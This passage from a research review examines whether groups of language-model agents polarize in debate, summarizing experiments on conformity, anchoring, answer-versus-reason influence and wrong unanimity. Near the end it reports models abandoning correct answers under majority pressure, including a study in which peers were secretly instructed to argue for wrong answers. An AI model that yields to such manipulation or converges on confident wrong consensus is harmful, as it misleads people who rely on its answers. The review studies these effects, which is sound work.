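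Kaplan and Miller found that informational influence was stronger on questions with a correct answer, while normative influence was stronger on questions of value or taste. Groups also seem to rely more on information when they are trying to find the right answer than when they want harmony, and informational influence is stronger when members answer privately than when they answer publicly.

*Effectiveness of Informational and Normative Influences in Group Decision-Making* reports an experiment that varied the group's goal. Participants exchanged notes with four other group members, but the experimenters had written the notes they received to carry either normative or informational influence. Some participants were instructed to focus on reaching the most correct decision, and others on good relations and harmony. Normative notes had more effect under the goal of harmony, and informational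 notes had more effect under the goal of correctness. Because the experimenters wrote the notes, they knew what each participant had received, which they could not have known in a free discussion. Participants could still read more into a note than its writer intended, but it is hard to explain why the notes' effects changed with the goal if one kind was simply stronger.

These findings do not fit easily with the evidence from the older dispute. Choice dilemmas have no correct answer, and how much risk to accept is largely a matter of values, so normative influence should be strong. Yet choice dilemmas supplied much of the best evidence for the persuasive arguments theory. Participants may have treated the dilemmas as problems to solve, because they were in a laboratory and had little reason to care what strangers thought of them. Another possible explanation is that normative and informational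 influence do not correspond to the two theories of polarization, because people can treat agreement itself as information.

Hale proposed that people look to others' positions when they are unsure how to answer, and rely on arguments they can think of themselves when the problem is clear. In an experiment without discussion, when the dilemmas were more ambiguous, others' answers influenced participants more and the type of dilemma influenced them less, as Hale had predicted. In a second experiment, with discussion, members of groups with ambiguous dilemmas reported that others' positions had influenced them more, but only the groups with clear dilemmas showed a choice shift.

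## Whether groups of language models become more extreme

Groups of language models did not polarize in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, in which Xuan Liu and colleagues modelled an experiment on Moscovici and Zavalloni's original study. Each group had four agents, which were copies of one model playing different participants. The agents started with ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from -3 to +3, an average of 1.5 in favour. They discussed a question until they agreed, and then each agent gave its own rating again. Across 24 configurations, which combined three models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen 3.7 Flash and Gemma 4 26B) with different prompt wordings, the average shift was -0.09, slightly towards neutral.

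People in like-minded groups still polarize. In an experiment reported in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), people who discussed an issue only with others on their own side moved from 2.08 to 2.39 points away from neutral, on a scale that extends 3 points each way. In groups that included both sides, the distance hardly changed (1.92 to 1.96).

The models' average shift is uncertain because the shift varied between configurations, with a standard deviation of 0.56. For 24 configurations, the standard error is about 0.11 and the 90% interval runs from roughly -0.28 to 0.10. A shift as large as the human one therefore looks unlikely in this setup, though the questions differed and the people started from more extreme positions. The result also depends on details of the setup. In twelve earlier runs with the same starting ratings, the average moved 0.58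 towards the centre, and one wording of the agents' profiles gave a shift of -0.44.

### Quick compromises and five instructions

The agents seem to have reached agreement by compromising. In 21 of the 24 runs, the final average was between 1 and 2. The agents also said little. A run had 2.5 speaking turns on average, and in a typical group at least one of the four agents never spoke. The task may have encouraged this, because the discussion ended as soon as the agents agreed. But Moscovici and Zavalloni also asked for agreement, and their students still polarized, so the demand for agreement can't be the whole explanation. Models may settle more readily than people. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) also reports that discussions between models converge more strongly than human ones.

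Liu and colleagues then tested possible causes of polarization by adding one of five sentences to every agent's profile. They expected four of the sentences to increase the shift and one to reduce it. The sentence expected to reduce it told agents that they would rather not hold the group up, and it lowered the shift by 0.23. This was the only effect that met the researchers' standard of a 90% interval entirely on the predicted side of zero. A wish not to hold the group up should bring members' ratings closer together without necessarily changing the average. Here the average fell, so the agents with high ratings must have changed their ratings more than the others did.

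The researchers represented persuasive arguments theory with the sentence "You find it easier to agree with an argument you have not heard before." It raised the shift by 0.19, which did not meet the standard. But this result is close to the one for the conformity sentence. The published figures imply intervals of about -0.02 to 0.40 for this sentence and 0.03 to 0.43 for the conformity sentence. And if none of the five sentences had any effect and the five tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass would still be about 23%.

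The sentence makes agents more receptive to new arguments without giving them any. All four agents ran on the same model and considered the same question, so they had few new arguments to offer each other. The researchers also assigned the agents' ratings, so the agents had to make up reasons for them, whereas people usually have reasons for the ratings they give. A better test of the theory would give each agent different facts about the question.

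The other three sentences had smaller effects. One of them, which told agents that they would rather say what they think than end up in the middle, increased the number of speaking turns from 2.5 to 6.2. But the shift rose by only 0.09, which was not a reliable increase, so the short discussions are probably not the only reason the groups failed to polarize.

### Accepting harm for the greater good

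Groups of models have shifted a good deal in other experiments. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six models moral dilemmas in which harming someone would benefit more people. Each model, alone, rated how acceptable the harmful act was, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), with 4 as neutral. In the group condition, two or three copies of the model discussed the dilemma for six rounds. Each copy ended every turn with a rating, then gave a final rating in private after the discussion.

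All six models accepted more harm in groups when the dilemma was personal, such as pushing one person to their death to save five. But for GPT-4.1, the increase was reliable only in groups of three. Across models, discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8, and pairs and groups of three shifted by similar amounts. Discussion produced no reliable change when the harm was indirect, such as flipping a switch that kills someone.

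The groups' shift toward accepting harm was mostly not polarization, because it went against the models' initial leaning. On personal dilemmas, the models working alone gave average ratings from 2.66 (GPT-4.1) to 3.56 (QwQ), all on the unacceptable side of the neutral point of 4, so polarization would have made the groups less willing to accept harm. A model may still have rated some dilemmas above 4 when working alone, and a rise on those would count as polarization.

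In one published example, two agents discussed a parent whom an enemy forces to give up one child or lose both. The first agent rated the parent's choice at 2 and the second at 3. Over the next ten turns the ratings were 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6 and 6, and in private the agents gave 7 and 6. The pair's average rose from 2.5 to 6.5, crossing neutral and leaving the initial range, which could not result from averaging the initial ratings. The early turns contain arguments, mainly that the parent acts under coercion. The later turns mostly praise and restate the earlier ones, yet the ratings keep rising. This is a single example, so it can't show whether the pattern is typical.

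Extra turns might explain the shift without any influence from peers. A model working alone answered once, while an agent in a group answered seven times and reread the discussion each time. Keshmirian and colleagues had no reflection control to rule this out. The kind of repetition Brauer and colleagues studied would not be enough to explain the shift, because repeating a low rating should strengthen it. The extra turns would have to push the models toward higher ratings, perhaps because a model that has condemned an act starts to produce excuses for it when it has to write more.

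The tone of the discussion could also affect the ratings. An emotion-classification program labeled approval as the main emotion in 12% of the arguments that models wrote alone and 33% of those from groups, while disapproval fell from 4% to 1%. Some of that approval is probably for the other agent's remarks, but a model that has just written praise may then rate the act higher.

The direction of the shift varied. On a separate set of dilemmas comparing actions with omissions, groups of GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 accepted harmful omissions less than the same models did alone, and groups of Qwen2.5 accepted harmful actions less. This is evidence against a universal drift towards accepting harm, but it would be evidence for polarization only if the models had already leaned against those omissions and actions when they answered alone.

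### A pull that does not come from peers

The anchor that Pokharel and Dantu proposed could explain how a group leaves its initial range. To describe their disease-diagnosis debates, they add it to the averaging rule as an extra term:

new position = current position + α × (neighbour's position - current position) + β × (anchor - current position)

Positions here are probabilities. α is the strength of the neighbour's influence, and β is the strength of the pull towards the anchor, a fixed position that the researchers estimate from the debate. If β is 0, the update rule is a DeGroot rule. If the anchor is the agent's initial position, the rule is a form of Friedkin and Johnsen's, and the group's positions cannot leave their initial range.

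Suppose all three agents start by giving a diagnosis a probability of 0.60 and have an anchor of 0.95. The neighbour's term is zero because the agents agree. If β is 0.34, the distance to the anchor shrinks by 34% each round, and after five rounds the probability is about 0.91. The agents have all become much surer without influencing each other. A real run with Meta's Llama-3.1-70B looked similar. The agents started with nearly identical beliefs, and the probability they gave to the correct disease, COVID, rose from 0.60 to 0.93.

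The full experiment had 90 runs, three for each combination of three models and ten diseases. To check that the anchors weren't just fitting noise, the researchers estimated them from two runs and used them to predict the changes in the third. They scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than always guessing the average change.

| | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-32B | gpt-oss-20b |
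|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that left the initial range by more than 0.10 | 77% | 23% | 27% |
| Average strength of the anchor's pull (β) | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Median distance of anchors outside the initial range | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Prediction score without an anchor (DeGroot) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Prediction score with an anchor | 0.44 | 0.08 | -0.94 |
| Runs in which the group's final diagnosis was correct | 43% | 57% | 57% |

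The pull was about equally strong in all three models, but only Llama's anchors were far outside the initial range. For the other two, the anchor did not improve predictions on average, and simple averaging did as well or better. Some of the contrast comes from using 0.10 as the threshold for leaving the range. At 0.02, all three models left it in about 75% of runs. Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge that their positive result depends on one model.

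If the anchor is an internal belief, it is unclear why a model's first answer would be so far from it. The prompts suggest two simpler explanations. The first prompt asked for probabilities before an explanation, so a model answered before writing its reasons and could then read them in the second round. That prompt also included a sample answer with a top probability of 0.40, which may have kept the first probabilities low, and the later prompts had no sample numbers. In both cases the answers would move regardless of what the neighbours had written. A reflection control would show how much of the movement peers cause.

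### Debate and the chance of being right

*Debate or Vote* (2025) argues that debate alone does not make agents more likely, on average, to give the right answer, as it should if debate pooled their evidence. The paper treats debate as a martingale, a random process whose expected next value equals its current value. For example, an agent might have a 70% chance of being right before it reads its peers' answers. If reading them raised that chance to 90% in half of all debates and lowered it to 50% in the other half, the average would still be 70%.

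Individual groups can become extreme even if the average opinion across groups doesn't change. Suppose three of four agents favour A and one favours B, and at each step one randomly chosen agent copies another chosen at random. The group eventually becomes unanimous, with a 3/4 probability of choosing A. Someone who watched a single group go from three supporters of A to four might call it polarization. But across many such groups, the average share for A stays at 75%, because a quarter of them end up unanimous for B.

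Voting makes better use of the same answers than debate does. If three agents are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 78% of the time (0.7^3 + 3 × 0.7^2 × 0.3). If they first debate until they all agree, and the debate leaves each agent's chance at 70%, a vote is right only 70% of the time because their answers are no longer independent.

The paper tests the martingale claim with two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, on problems in formal logic. The researchers reran the next round of a debate five times and found the average accuracy was close to that of the round before. But in another design, where every agent saw all the others, Qwen's accuracy fell between the first and fifth rounds from 49% to 40% on formal logic, from 54% to 49% on arithmetic and from 77% to 73% on school maths problems. It stayed at 80% on medical questions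 and rose from 82% to 83% on one test of common sense.

The declines do not fit a martingale, which should have no trend in either direction. They do support the paper's practical point, since five rounds of debate brought almost no improvement on any of these tasks and made some results worse. The claim is less likely to hold for stronger models. A model that can recognise a correct proof should move towards the right answer more often than away from it, so its expected accuracy would rise.

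### Larger groups

These experiments used small groups, some of two to four agents, and their results may not hold for larger ones. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied groups ranging from two agents to many thousands in a naming game. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, and the agents exchange no arguments. To simulate large groups, the researchers recorded how likely each model was to pick each word after every possible recent history.

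Groups almost always settled on one word, and the choice became more predictable in larger groups. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and then 100% as the groups got larger. Some groups amplified a preference that single agents already had, some developed one where single agents had none, and some reversed the single agents' preference. Llama agents, for example, individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

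An agent's first choice is a poor guide to the group's choice because it doesn't show how the agent responds after a mismatch. If agents switch to one word slightly more readily than to the other, the imbalance builds up over many encounters. A few chance early choices can outweigh this imbalance in a small group, but in a large group they average out, and the group settles on the word that agents switch to more readily.

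Only the amplified preferences fit the definition of group polarization; the reversals are its opposite. The agents also earned points for matching, which gave them a reason to agree regardless of which word was better. Still, Flint and colleagues show that a group of models can become unanimous without exchanging reasons, and that results from three agents may not hold for thirty.

### Drift towards agreement

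The wording of the question may also cause a one-way shift. *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (Cau and Pansanella, 2025) found that groups of models debating a statement consistently moved towards agreeing with it. Agents more readily accepted an opinion if it was more favourable to the statement as worded. Their arguments often contained logical fallacies, and some of these fallacies helped to change other agents' opinions, so a shift that follows an argument does not show that the argument was good.

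Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, tested whether this drift could overcome a large majority. They placed 100 agents in a network to debate whether a ship remains the same ship after someone has replaced all its parts. In some runs, 90 agents started at "strongly disagree" and 10 at "strongly agree". An agent moved one step towards a neighbour's opinion on a seven-point scale if it accepted the neighbour's argument, and one step away if it rejected it.

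The result depended on the model and the network. When every link in the network joined agents from opposite camps, "agree" became the most common opinion among Llama 3.2 3B agents, even though 90% had started at "strongly disagree". When the camps were less mixed, the Llama agents mostly stayed on the disagreeing side. Gemma 3 4B agents hardly moved in any network. When agents were told how opinions were distributed among their neighbours, the Llama agents moved to "agree" in every network except the one that kept the camps apart. The Gemma agents also shifted substantially, but only when every link joined opposite camps.

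A shift from 90% "strongly disagree" to mostly "agree" is the opposite of group polarization, but the design made polarization difficult. The majority started at the end of the scale, so it could not become more extreme, and the rules did not allow two agents with the same opinion to influence each other. In the network where every link joined opposite camps, majority agents also interacted only with minority agents. If agents had only averaged the opinions they received, the two camps would have had equal influence overall, and the group would have settled near neutral. The Llama agents went past neutral, which suggests an additional pull towards agreement.

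The experiment used only the statement that the ship is the same, so it is unclear whether the agents were drifting towards that answer or towards whatever statement they were debating. Cau and colleagues mention that they used the opposite statement in an earlier study, where the effect of the wording depended heavily on the model.

### Reversing the initial leaning

The decisive test for group polarization is to reverse the group's initial leaning and see whether the shift reverses as well. Moscovici and Zavalloni's students passed a rough version of it, since discussion strengthened both a favourable view and an unfavourable one. For models, an experimenter could give the same question to groups that start at 0, 1, 2 and 3 and to groups that start at 0, -1, -2 and -3. If D is a drift in a fixed direction and P is the movement further in whichever direction the group already leans, then:

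shift of groups leaning in favour = D + P

shift of groups leaning against = D - P

The drift, D, is half the sum of the two shifts, and the polarization, P, is half their difference. If groups leaning in favour move by +0.5 and groups leaning against move by -0.1, the drift is 0.2 and the polarization is 0.3. A negative P means groups move back towards neutral. The calculation assumes that both effects are equally strong on the two sides, which may not be true when groups start near the end of a scale.

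Liu and colleagues tested only groups that leaned in favour. The shift of -0.09 in these groups could mean that very little happened, or that polarization of 0.2 and a drift of -0.29 nearly cancelled out. Testing groups that lean against would distinguish these two explanations.

Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) came closer to a reversal test in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, although their agents did not discuss their choices. They prompted copies of Llama-3.3-70B to be cautious, neutral or risk-taking. The agents chose among nine locations, where higher numbers meant larger rewards but a greater risk from a predator. They chose first alone and then in pairs, with each pair's location halfway between its members' two choices.

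Pairs of risk-takers chose an average location of 6.93, compared with 7.18 for risk-takers on their own. Pairs with one cautious and one neutral agent averaged 4.14, compared with 3.78 for the two types on their own (3.11 for cautious agents and 4.45 for neutral ones). The riskier pairs became more cautious and the more cautious pairs became riskier. If the middle location, 5, is taken as neutral, P is about -0.3 and D is less than 0.1, so the agents moved toward the middle with hardly any drift.

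This is weak evidence about panels, because the game gave agents a reason to moderate. The predator caught risk-takers in 58% of their solo trials, which is a good reason for caution whatever a partner does. The middle location is also not a natural neutral point, and the experiment had no pairs of cautious agents to compare with the pairs of risk-takers.

A full test would reverse both the wording of the statement and the group's leaning. The table gives the shift each cause would produce alone, described in terms of the original statement.

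| Cause of the shift | Group leans in favour | Group leans against | Same groups, with the statement reworded as its opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group polarization | Further in favour | Further against | No change, because the shift still follows the group's leaning |
| Drift towards one answer | Towards that answer | Towards the same answer | No change, because the shift still goes towards the same answer |
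| Drift towards agreeing | In favour | In favour | Both groups shift against the original statement |
| Compromise around a middle position | Little or no shift in the average | Little or no shift in the average | No change |

The test also needs a reflection control, in which agents answer the same number of times on their own. An agent that becomes more confident each time it answers will move further toward whichever side it started on, so it would pass the reversal test even without peers. Subtracting the shift of the agents working alone from the shift of those in groups leaves the part that comes from the group.

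The experimenter also has to decide how to create the agents' leanings. Assigning ratings is simple, but the agents then lack reasons for them. The experimenter can instead collect many answers to the same question and group agents that lean the same way. Some of those answers will be extreme by chance, and the agents that gave them will tend to give milder ones when asked again, which could hide real polarization. Agents selected the same way for the reflection control would show the same tendency, so subtracting their shift should remove most of it.

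## Model experiments that separate peers' answers from their reasons

A reversal test can show whether a group of models polarizes, but not what causes its members to shift. To find the cause, an experimenter has to control what each model sees of the others' work. Two studies from 2026 did this. One counted how many answers changed when models saw nothing from their peers, then peers' answers, then answers with reasons. The other divided peers' messages into parts and measured how strongly each part influenced the model reading them. Answers seemed to have more influence in the first study, and reasons in the second.

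### Counting changed answers

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answer 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. The copies disagreed on 1,048 questions. The researchers had full records for 1,040 of these, which gives 5,200 pairs of an agent and a question. Each agent then answered again in three separate runs, all starting from its first answer:

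- In the reflection run, the agent saw the question and its own previous answer, and the prompt asked it to reconsider.
- In the answer-only run, the prompt also listed the other four agents' answers.
- In the full-reasoning run, the prompt listed the other agents' answers and their reasoning.

Agents changed 37% of their answers with no peers present, 47% when they saw peers' answers, and 51% when they also saw peers' reasons. Most of the changes in an ordinary debate might therefore have happened without any peers.

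The researchers then sorted the pairs in a fixed order. They first set aside the 1,923 pairs that had changed in the reflection run. Of the 3,277 stable pairs that remained, 960 (29.3%) switched to a peer's answer on seeing answers alone. Another 487 resisted that too, and switched to a peer's answer only when they saw reasons. (A further 1,687 never changed, and 143 followed some other pattern.)

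| When the answer changed | Pairs | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On reflection alone | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| On seeing peers' answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Only on seeing peers' reasons | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Agents that changed their answers only when they saw their peers' reasons switched from right to wrong slightly more often than from wrong to right. This isn't a fair test of reasons in general, because the group excludes agents that could be corrected by answers alone.

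The 29.3% is probably too high as an estimate of peer influence, because GPT-4o's answers can vary between runs. The five copies disagreed on about a fifth of the questions even though the researchers had set the model's randomness to zero. An agent may therefore keep its answer in the reflection run and change it in the answer-only run purely by chance. Since the agents are copies, the new answer will often match one a peer gave. A second reflection run would show how many of the 960 would have changed anyway. The rise in the overall rate of change, about 10 points for answers and 4 more for reasons, is a more cautious estimate of the peers' effect.

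Even that rise depends on the model. On the same test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers on reflection and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. When Qwen3-Plus saw its peers' answers, it changed only 48%, so seeing them seems to have made its answers more stable.

On the questions that had divided the agents, their average accuracy rose from 37% initially to 42% after reflection, 44% after seeing peers' answers and 46% after seeing peers' full reasoning. But over all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time both after reflection and after full reasoning. Compared with reflection, full reasoning corrected 107 majority votes but made another 107 wrong. An agent can also improve without changing the vote, by joining a majority that is already right. Full reasoning also used 57% more text.

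### Measuring the pull of each part of a message

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, studied three small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Groups of three copies debated 2,400 questions about knowledge, values and safety. The researchers picked out cases in which an agent had answered X and a peer had answered Y. They then read off the probabilities the agent gave to each option just before it stated an answer, and calculated:

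preference for the peer's answer = log p(Y) - log p(X)

This scale is measured in logits. At 0, the agent is equally likely to choose X and Y. Each increase of 1 multiplies the odds of Y against X by about 2.7, whatever the starting odds. The scale can therefore measure influence that is too weak to change the agent's answer.

The researchers showed each agent its peers' full messages, only their answers, or only their reasons with the final-answer line removed, and compared its preference with the one it had without seeing peers. On Qwen, answers alone moved the preference by 0.59 logits, reasons alone by 1.31 and full messages by 1.95. These shifts multiply the odds of the peer's answer by about 1.8, 3.7 and 7.0. Reasons made up 69% of the sum of the two separate shifts, or 1.31 / (0.59 + 1.31). That share was 60% on Gemma. On values questions, the only category with a published figure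 for all three models, it was between 66% and 70%.

These shares probably overstate what the arguments contribute. The researchers removed only the last line, so a peer whose calculation reached 14 still gave its answer. Experimenters who tried to present people's arguments without revealing their positions had the same problem. Reasons are also much longer than answers, and length may have its own effect.

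If peers' reasons already reveal their answer, adding the answer line to the reasons should have less effect than showing the answer line alone. This seems to hold for Gemma, where the separate effects of the reasons and the answer line add up to 0.43 logits more than the effect of the full message. For Qwen, the answer line had about as much effect when added to the reasons (0.64) as it did alone (0.59), and for Llama the full message had more effect than the sum of the two separate effects. Part of the answer line's effect may come from copying, because the measurement began the agent's answer with the same phrase that its peers had used in their last lines.

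On Qwen, another agent's answer without its reasons had more effect on knowledge questions (1.01 logits) than on values questions (0.60) or safety questions (0.25). People also rely more on informational influence when a question has a correct answer. This pattern would be expected if the model treats another agent's answer as evidence, since there is less for the answer to be evidence of on a values question.

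### Why the two studies seem to disagree

In the experiment with GPT-4o, 1,447 stable pairs switched to a peer's answer, and two thirds of them did so when shown only answers, without reasons. With Qwen, more than two thirds of the measured influence came from reasons. Both results can be true of the same agent. The table applies Qwen's average shifts to three invented agents that differ only in how strongly they initially prefer X. It gives the probability of Y as a share of the combined probability of X and Y.

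| Before seeing peers | After answers only | After reasons only | After full messages | How the count would classify the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 55% | 71% | 82% | Moved by answers |
| 20% | 31% | 48% | 64% | Moved only by reasons |
| 5% | 9% | 16% | 27% | Never moved |

All three agents receive the same answers and reasons, and the reasons have the larger effect on each. But the count attributes a change to answers whenever answers alone are enough to move an agent past its tipping point, as they are for the first agent, even though reasons would have moved it further. If many agents start close to the tipping point, most changes will be attributed to answers. A design that showed reasons first would therefore have attributed some of the 960 to reasons.

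The setups also differed in that GPT-4o saw four peers' answers and the smaller models saw at most two, so a list of answers could show GPT-4o more agreement. The full-reasoning run showed answers as well as reasons, so it doesn't measure the effect of reasons alone.

Neither study varied whether an argument was new to the agent reading it. Because the agents were copies of one model, an agent may have changed its answer in response to a reason it had already written down. Testing persuasive arguments theory would require sorting the peers' arguments by whether they appeared in the reading agent's own first response. Whether debates produce any new arguments is a separate question.

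Hao and colleagues did vary the content of the reasons in a smaller experiment. They told a model that its previous answer was correct, then showed it one peer with a wrong answer. Depending on the condition, the peer gave only the answer, asserted that it was correct, added generic text (the option suits the question and nothing rules it out), or gave a plausible but mistaken argument about the question. The table shows how often the model adopted the wrong answer in 500 cases.

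| What the peer offered | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 64% | 20% | 23% |
| Answer with an assertion that it is correct | 65% | 24% | 38% |
| Answer with generic text | 78% | 12% | 36% |
| Answer with a mistaken argument | 87% | 37% | 54% |

Mistaken arguments persuaded all three models more often than generic text did, so the content of an argument seems to matter. Compared with a bare assertion, generic text raised adoption of the peer's answer in GPT-4o and lowered it in DeepSeek. The rates are not typical of debates, because the researchers chose questions on which peers' reasons had seemed to mislead GPT-4o, and in 193 of the 500 cases the peer's wrong answer was GPT-4o's own initial answer.

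### Authorship and track record

A message can gain or lose influence without any change to its text. Batra and colleagues showed an agent its own earlier response labeled as a peer's, and the peer's response labeled as its own. In a separate test, they described the peer as a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions.

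| Change in the label or description | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text labelled as the reader's own | +0.75 | +1.09 | +1.30 |
| Strong track record in place of a poor one | +0.56 | +0.88 | +1.91 |
| Professor in place of an ordinary person | +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.79 |
| Professor with a poor record, compared with no description | -0.20 | -0.99 | -0.97 |

The figures are in logits, so labelling a text as the model's own doubled its odds on Qwen and nearly quadrupled them on Gemma. Moving the text elsewhere in the prompt had almost no effect. The arguments were identical in each comparison, so persuasive arguments theory can explain the difference only if the label changes how carefully the model reads them.

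Track record mattered more than status in all three models. This makes sense if they treat an answer as evidence, because a track record shows more directly than a title how often the source is right. The models gave a professor with a poor record less weight than a peer with no description, which they would not have done if they mainly deferred to rank.

Some evidence suggests that models also respond to social pressure. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), five of six models conformed more when they expected an evaluation. Expecting an evaluation doesn't make peers' answers more likely to be correct, so this increase is hard to explain as the use of evidence. But a model may have learned from human writing that people conform in such situations, and it could reproduce the pattern without wanting anyone's approval.

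### Revisions fixed before the reader writes

Models usually write out their reasoning before they give a revised answer. To test whether this reasoning causes the revision, Batra and colleagues interrupted agents that had read their peers' messages but had not yet written anything, and made them answer at once. They looked only at cases in which the agent went on to change its answer.

When Qwen changed its answer in debate, its immediate answer already matched its final one 65% of the time, compared with 22% in reflection. The figures were 52% and 35% for Llama, and 49% and 13% for Gemma. Replacing the agent's reasoning with neutral filler of the same length left Qwen's gap intact.

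So in about half of the revisions or more, the agent's own written reasoning came after the new answer was already its first choice. This counts against one way of rescuing persuasive arguments theory, in which a peer's position works by prompting the reader to think of reasons, at least if that thinking has to happen on the page. It doesn't count against persuasion by the peer's reasons, because the agents had read those before the interruption. (Whether such an early reading shows what a model believes is a further question, which belongs with the evidence on sincerity.)

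### Wrong unanimity and effective independent voters

Influence between agents can lead them to agree on a wrong answer, an effect that accuracy doesn't measure. Batra and colleagues measured wrong unanimity, in which all three agents give the same incorrect answer. For Qwen, it occurred on 9.8% of questions after three rounds of debate and 6.6% after three rounds of reflection. For Llama, the figures were 19.2% and 11.8%. Across the three models, the rate was 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher after debate than after reflection. A majority vote after debate was only about 1.2 points more accurate than a vote on the first answers for Qwen and Gemma, and Llama's gain of 0.5 points could have been chance.

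Debate can make a panel unanimously wrong more often without changing the accuracy of its majority vote, because it turns 2-to-1 splits into agreement. If the two were wrong, the vote was already wrong before debate, but afterward no dissenting answer remains to warn a person who relies on disagreement.

Groups that started with a 2 to 1 split and ended unanimous settled on the majority's answer 76% of the time for Qwen, 73% for Llama and 83% for Gemma. In the random-copying process described earlier, the majority's answer would win two thirds of the time. Qwen and Gemma clearly exceeded that rate, while Llama's interval (67% to 80%) was only just above it. This is the study's closest result to group polarization, because these groups moved further in the direction they already leaned, and did so slightly more often than they would by random copying.

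To express how much the agents depend on each other, the researchers calculated the number of effective independent voters. Score each agent 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the scores of n agents all have variance v, and any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is v(1 + (n - 1)ρ) / n. The average of m independent agents has variance v / m. Setting the two equal gives m = n / (1 + (n - 1)ρ), which for three agents is:

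effective independent voters = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

If the agents' errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the three count as three. If ρ is 0.5, they count as 1.5, and if they are always right or wrong together, they count as one. (The formula matches the noise in an average, so for a majority vote it is an approximation.)

On questions that initially divided the agents, twelve rounds of debate left 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters, while twelve rounds of reflection left 1.70 to 2.10. Those figures imply correlations of at least 0.90 after debate and at most about 0.38 after reflection. Even when copies of a model never communicate, their answers overlap considerably because the same questions tend to be hard for all of them. Over all the questions with a reference answer, three rounds of reflection left only 1.27 to 1.62 effective voters, and debate left 1.07.

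If the figure is near 1, someone who has heard one of the three final answers learns almost nothing from the other two. This doesn't mean that debate made the answers worse, because three reviewers who honestly pool separate evidence, and all move from 70% to 93%, will also be right or wrong together afterwards.

### How many peers agree

In another experiment by Hao and colleagues, agents that had started with a wrong answer saw four peers' answers without reasons. When none of the four peers was correct, 5.6% of the agents ended up with the right answer. The figure was 14% with one correct peer, 61% with two and 89% with three. The largest increase came when the correct answer was no longer in the minority among the peers, so the agents responded more to the balance of opinion than to the presence of the right answer.

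In the main experiment, seeing peers' reasons made correct agents with no support from their four peers more likely to abandon their answer, though one might expect the better argument to win on a question of fact. Of these agents, 68% gave up the correct answer when they saw only the others' answers, and 96% did when they also saw the reasons, but this group had only 98 cases. Wrong agents with no support but at least one correct peer also corrected themselves more often with reasons, 76% of the time compared with 60% without. When three peers agreed with an agent, reasons made little difference.

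Reasons therefore seem to increase a majority's influence. This is consistent with persuasive arguments theory, since four opponents who explain themselves give the lone agent four explanations of why its view is wrong. But in an ordinary debate, an experimenter who changes the number of peers in the majority also changes the balance of arguments.

Other models also yielded to a majority. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), Ko, Shin and colleagues gave a model the answers and reasons of five peers, some of which had secret instructions to argue for a wrong answer. Most models' accuracy held up against one or two such peers but collapsed when there were three of the five. Once a group reaches a certain size, adding more peers who agree may have little effect. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier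 Large Language Models* (2026), ten peers often moved a model no more than five did, and models hardly conformed to answers far from any they would have given themselves.

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, argue that wrong majorities sway models more than correct ones do. They showed four small models the answers of six simulated peers, without reasons. Models that were initially correct became wrong 15.6% of the time when the peers were split and 62.9% of the time when all six agreed on a wrong answer. Unanimous correct peers had a smaller effect, raising corrections from 32.7% to 51.5%. The models varied widely. Peers who agreed on a wrong answer misled Qwen2.5-7B in 95.5% of cases and Gemma-2-9B in 18.4%.

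The comparison is uneven, though, because the correct answer already led by two votes in the split condition, where three peers gave it and the other three each gave a different wrong answer. Moving to six correct peers raises that lead by four votes, while moving to six wrong peers shifts the margin by eight, from a lead of two to a deficit of six. The questions that models first got wrong were probably also harder, as Qu and colleagues acknowledge. When Hao and colleagues compared agents with equal support for their first answers, and counted wrong agents only if a correct peer was available, corrections were about 9 points more common than changes from right to wrong.

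### Authority, ability and length

Titles somewhat influence models even when they carry no information about accuracy. In the split condition, Qu and colleagues' models abandoned correct answers 20.6% of the time when one peer was called a "team leader" or something similar, up from 15.6% without the title. When the number of peers with titles rose from one to five, the rate of switching to their answer rose by about 30 percentage points if it was correct and 28 if it was wrong. Most of that increase may come from the number of peers giving the answer rather than their titles, because the peers without titles always gave the opposing answer, so the titled side grew from one of six peers to five of six.

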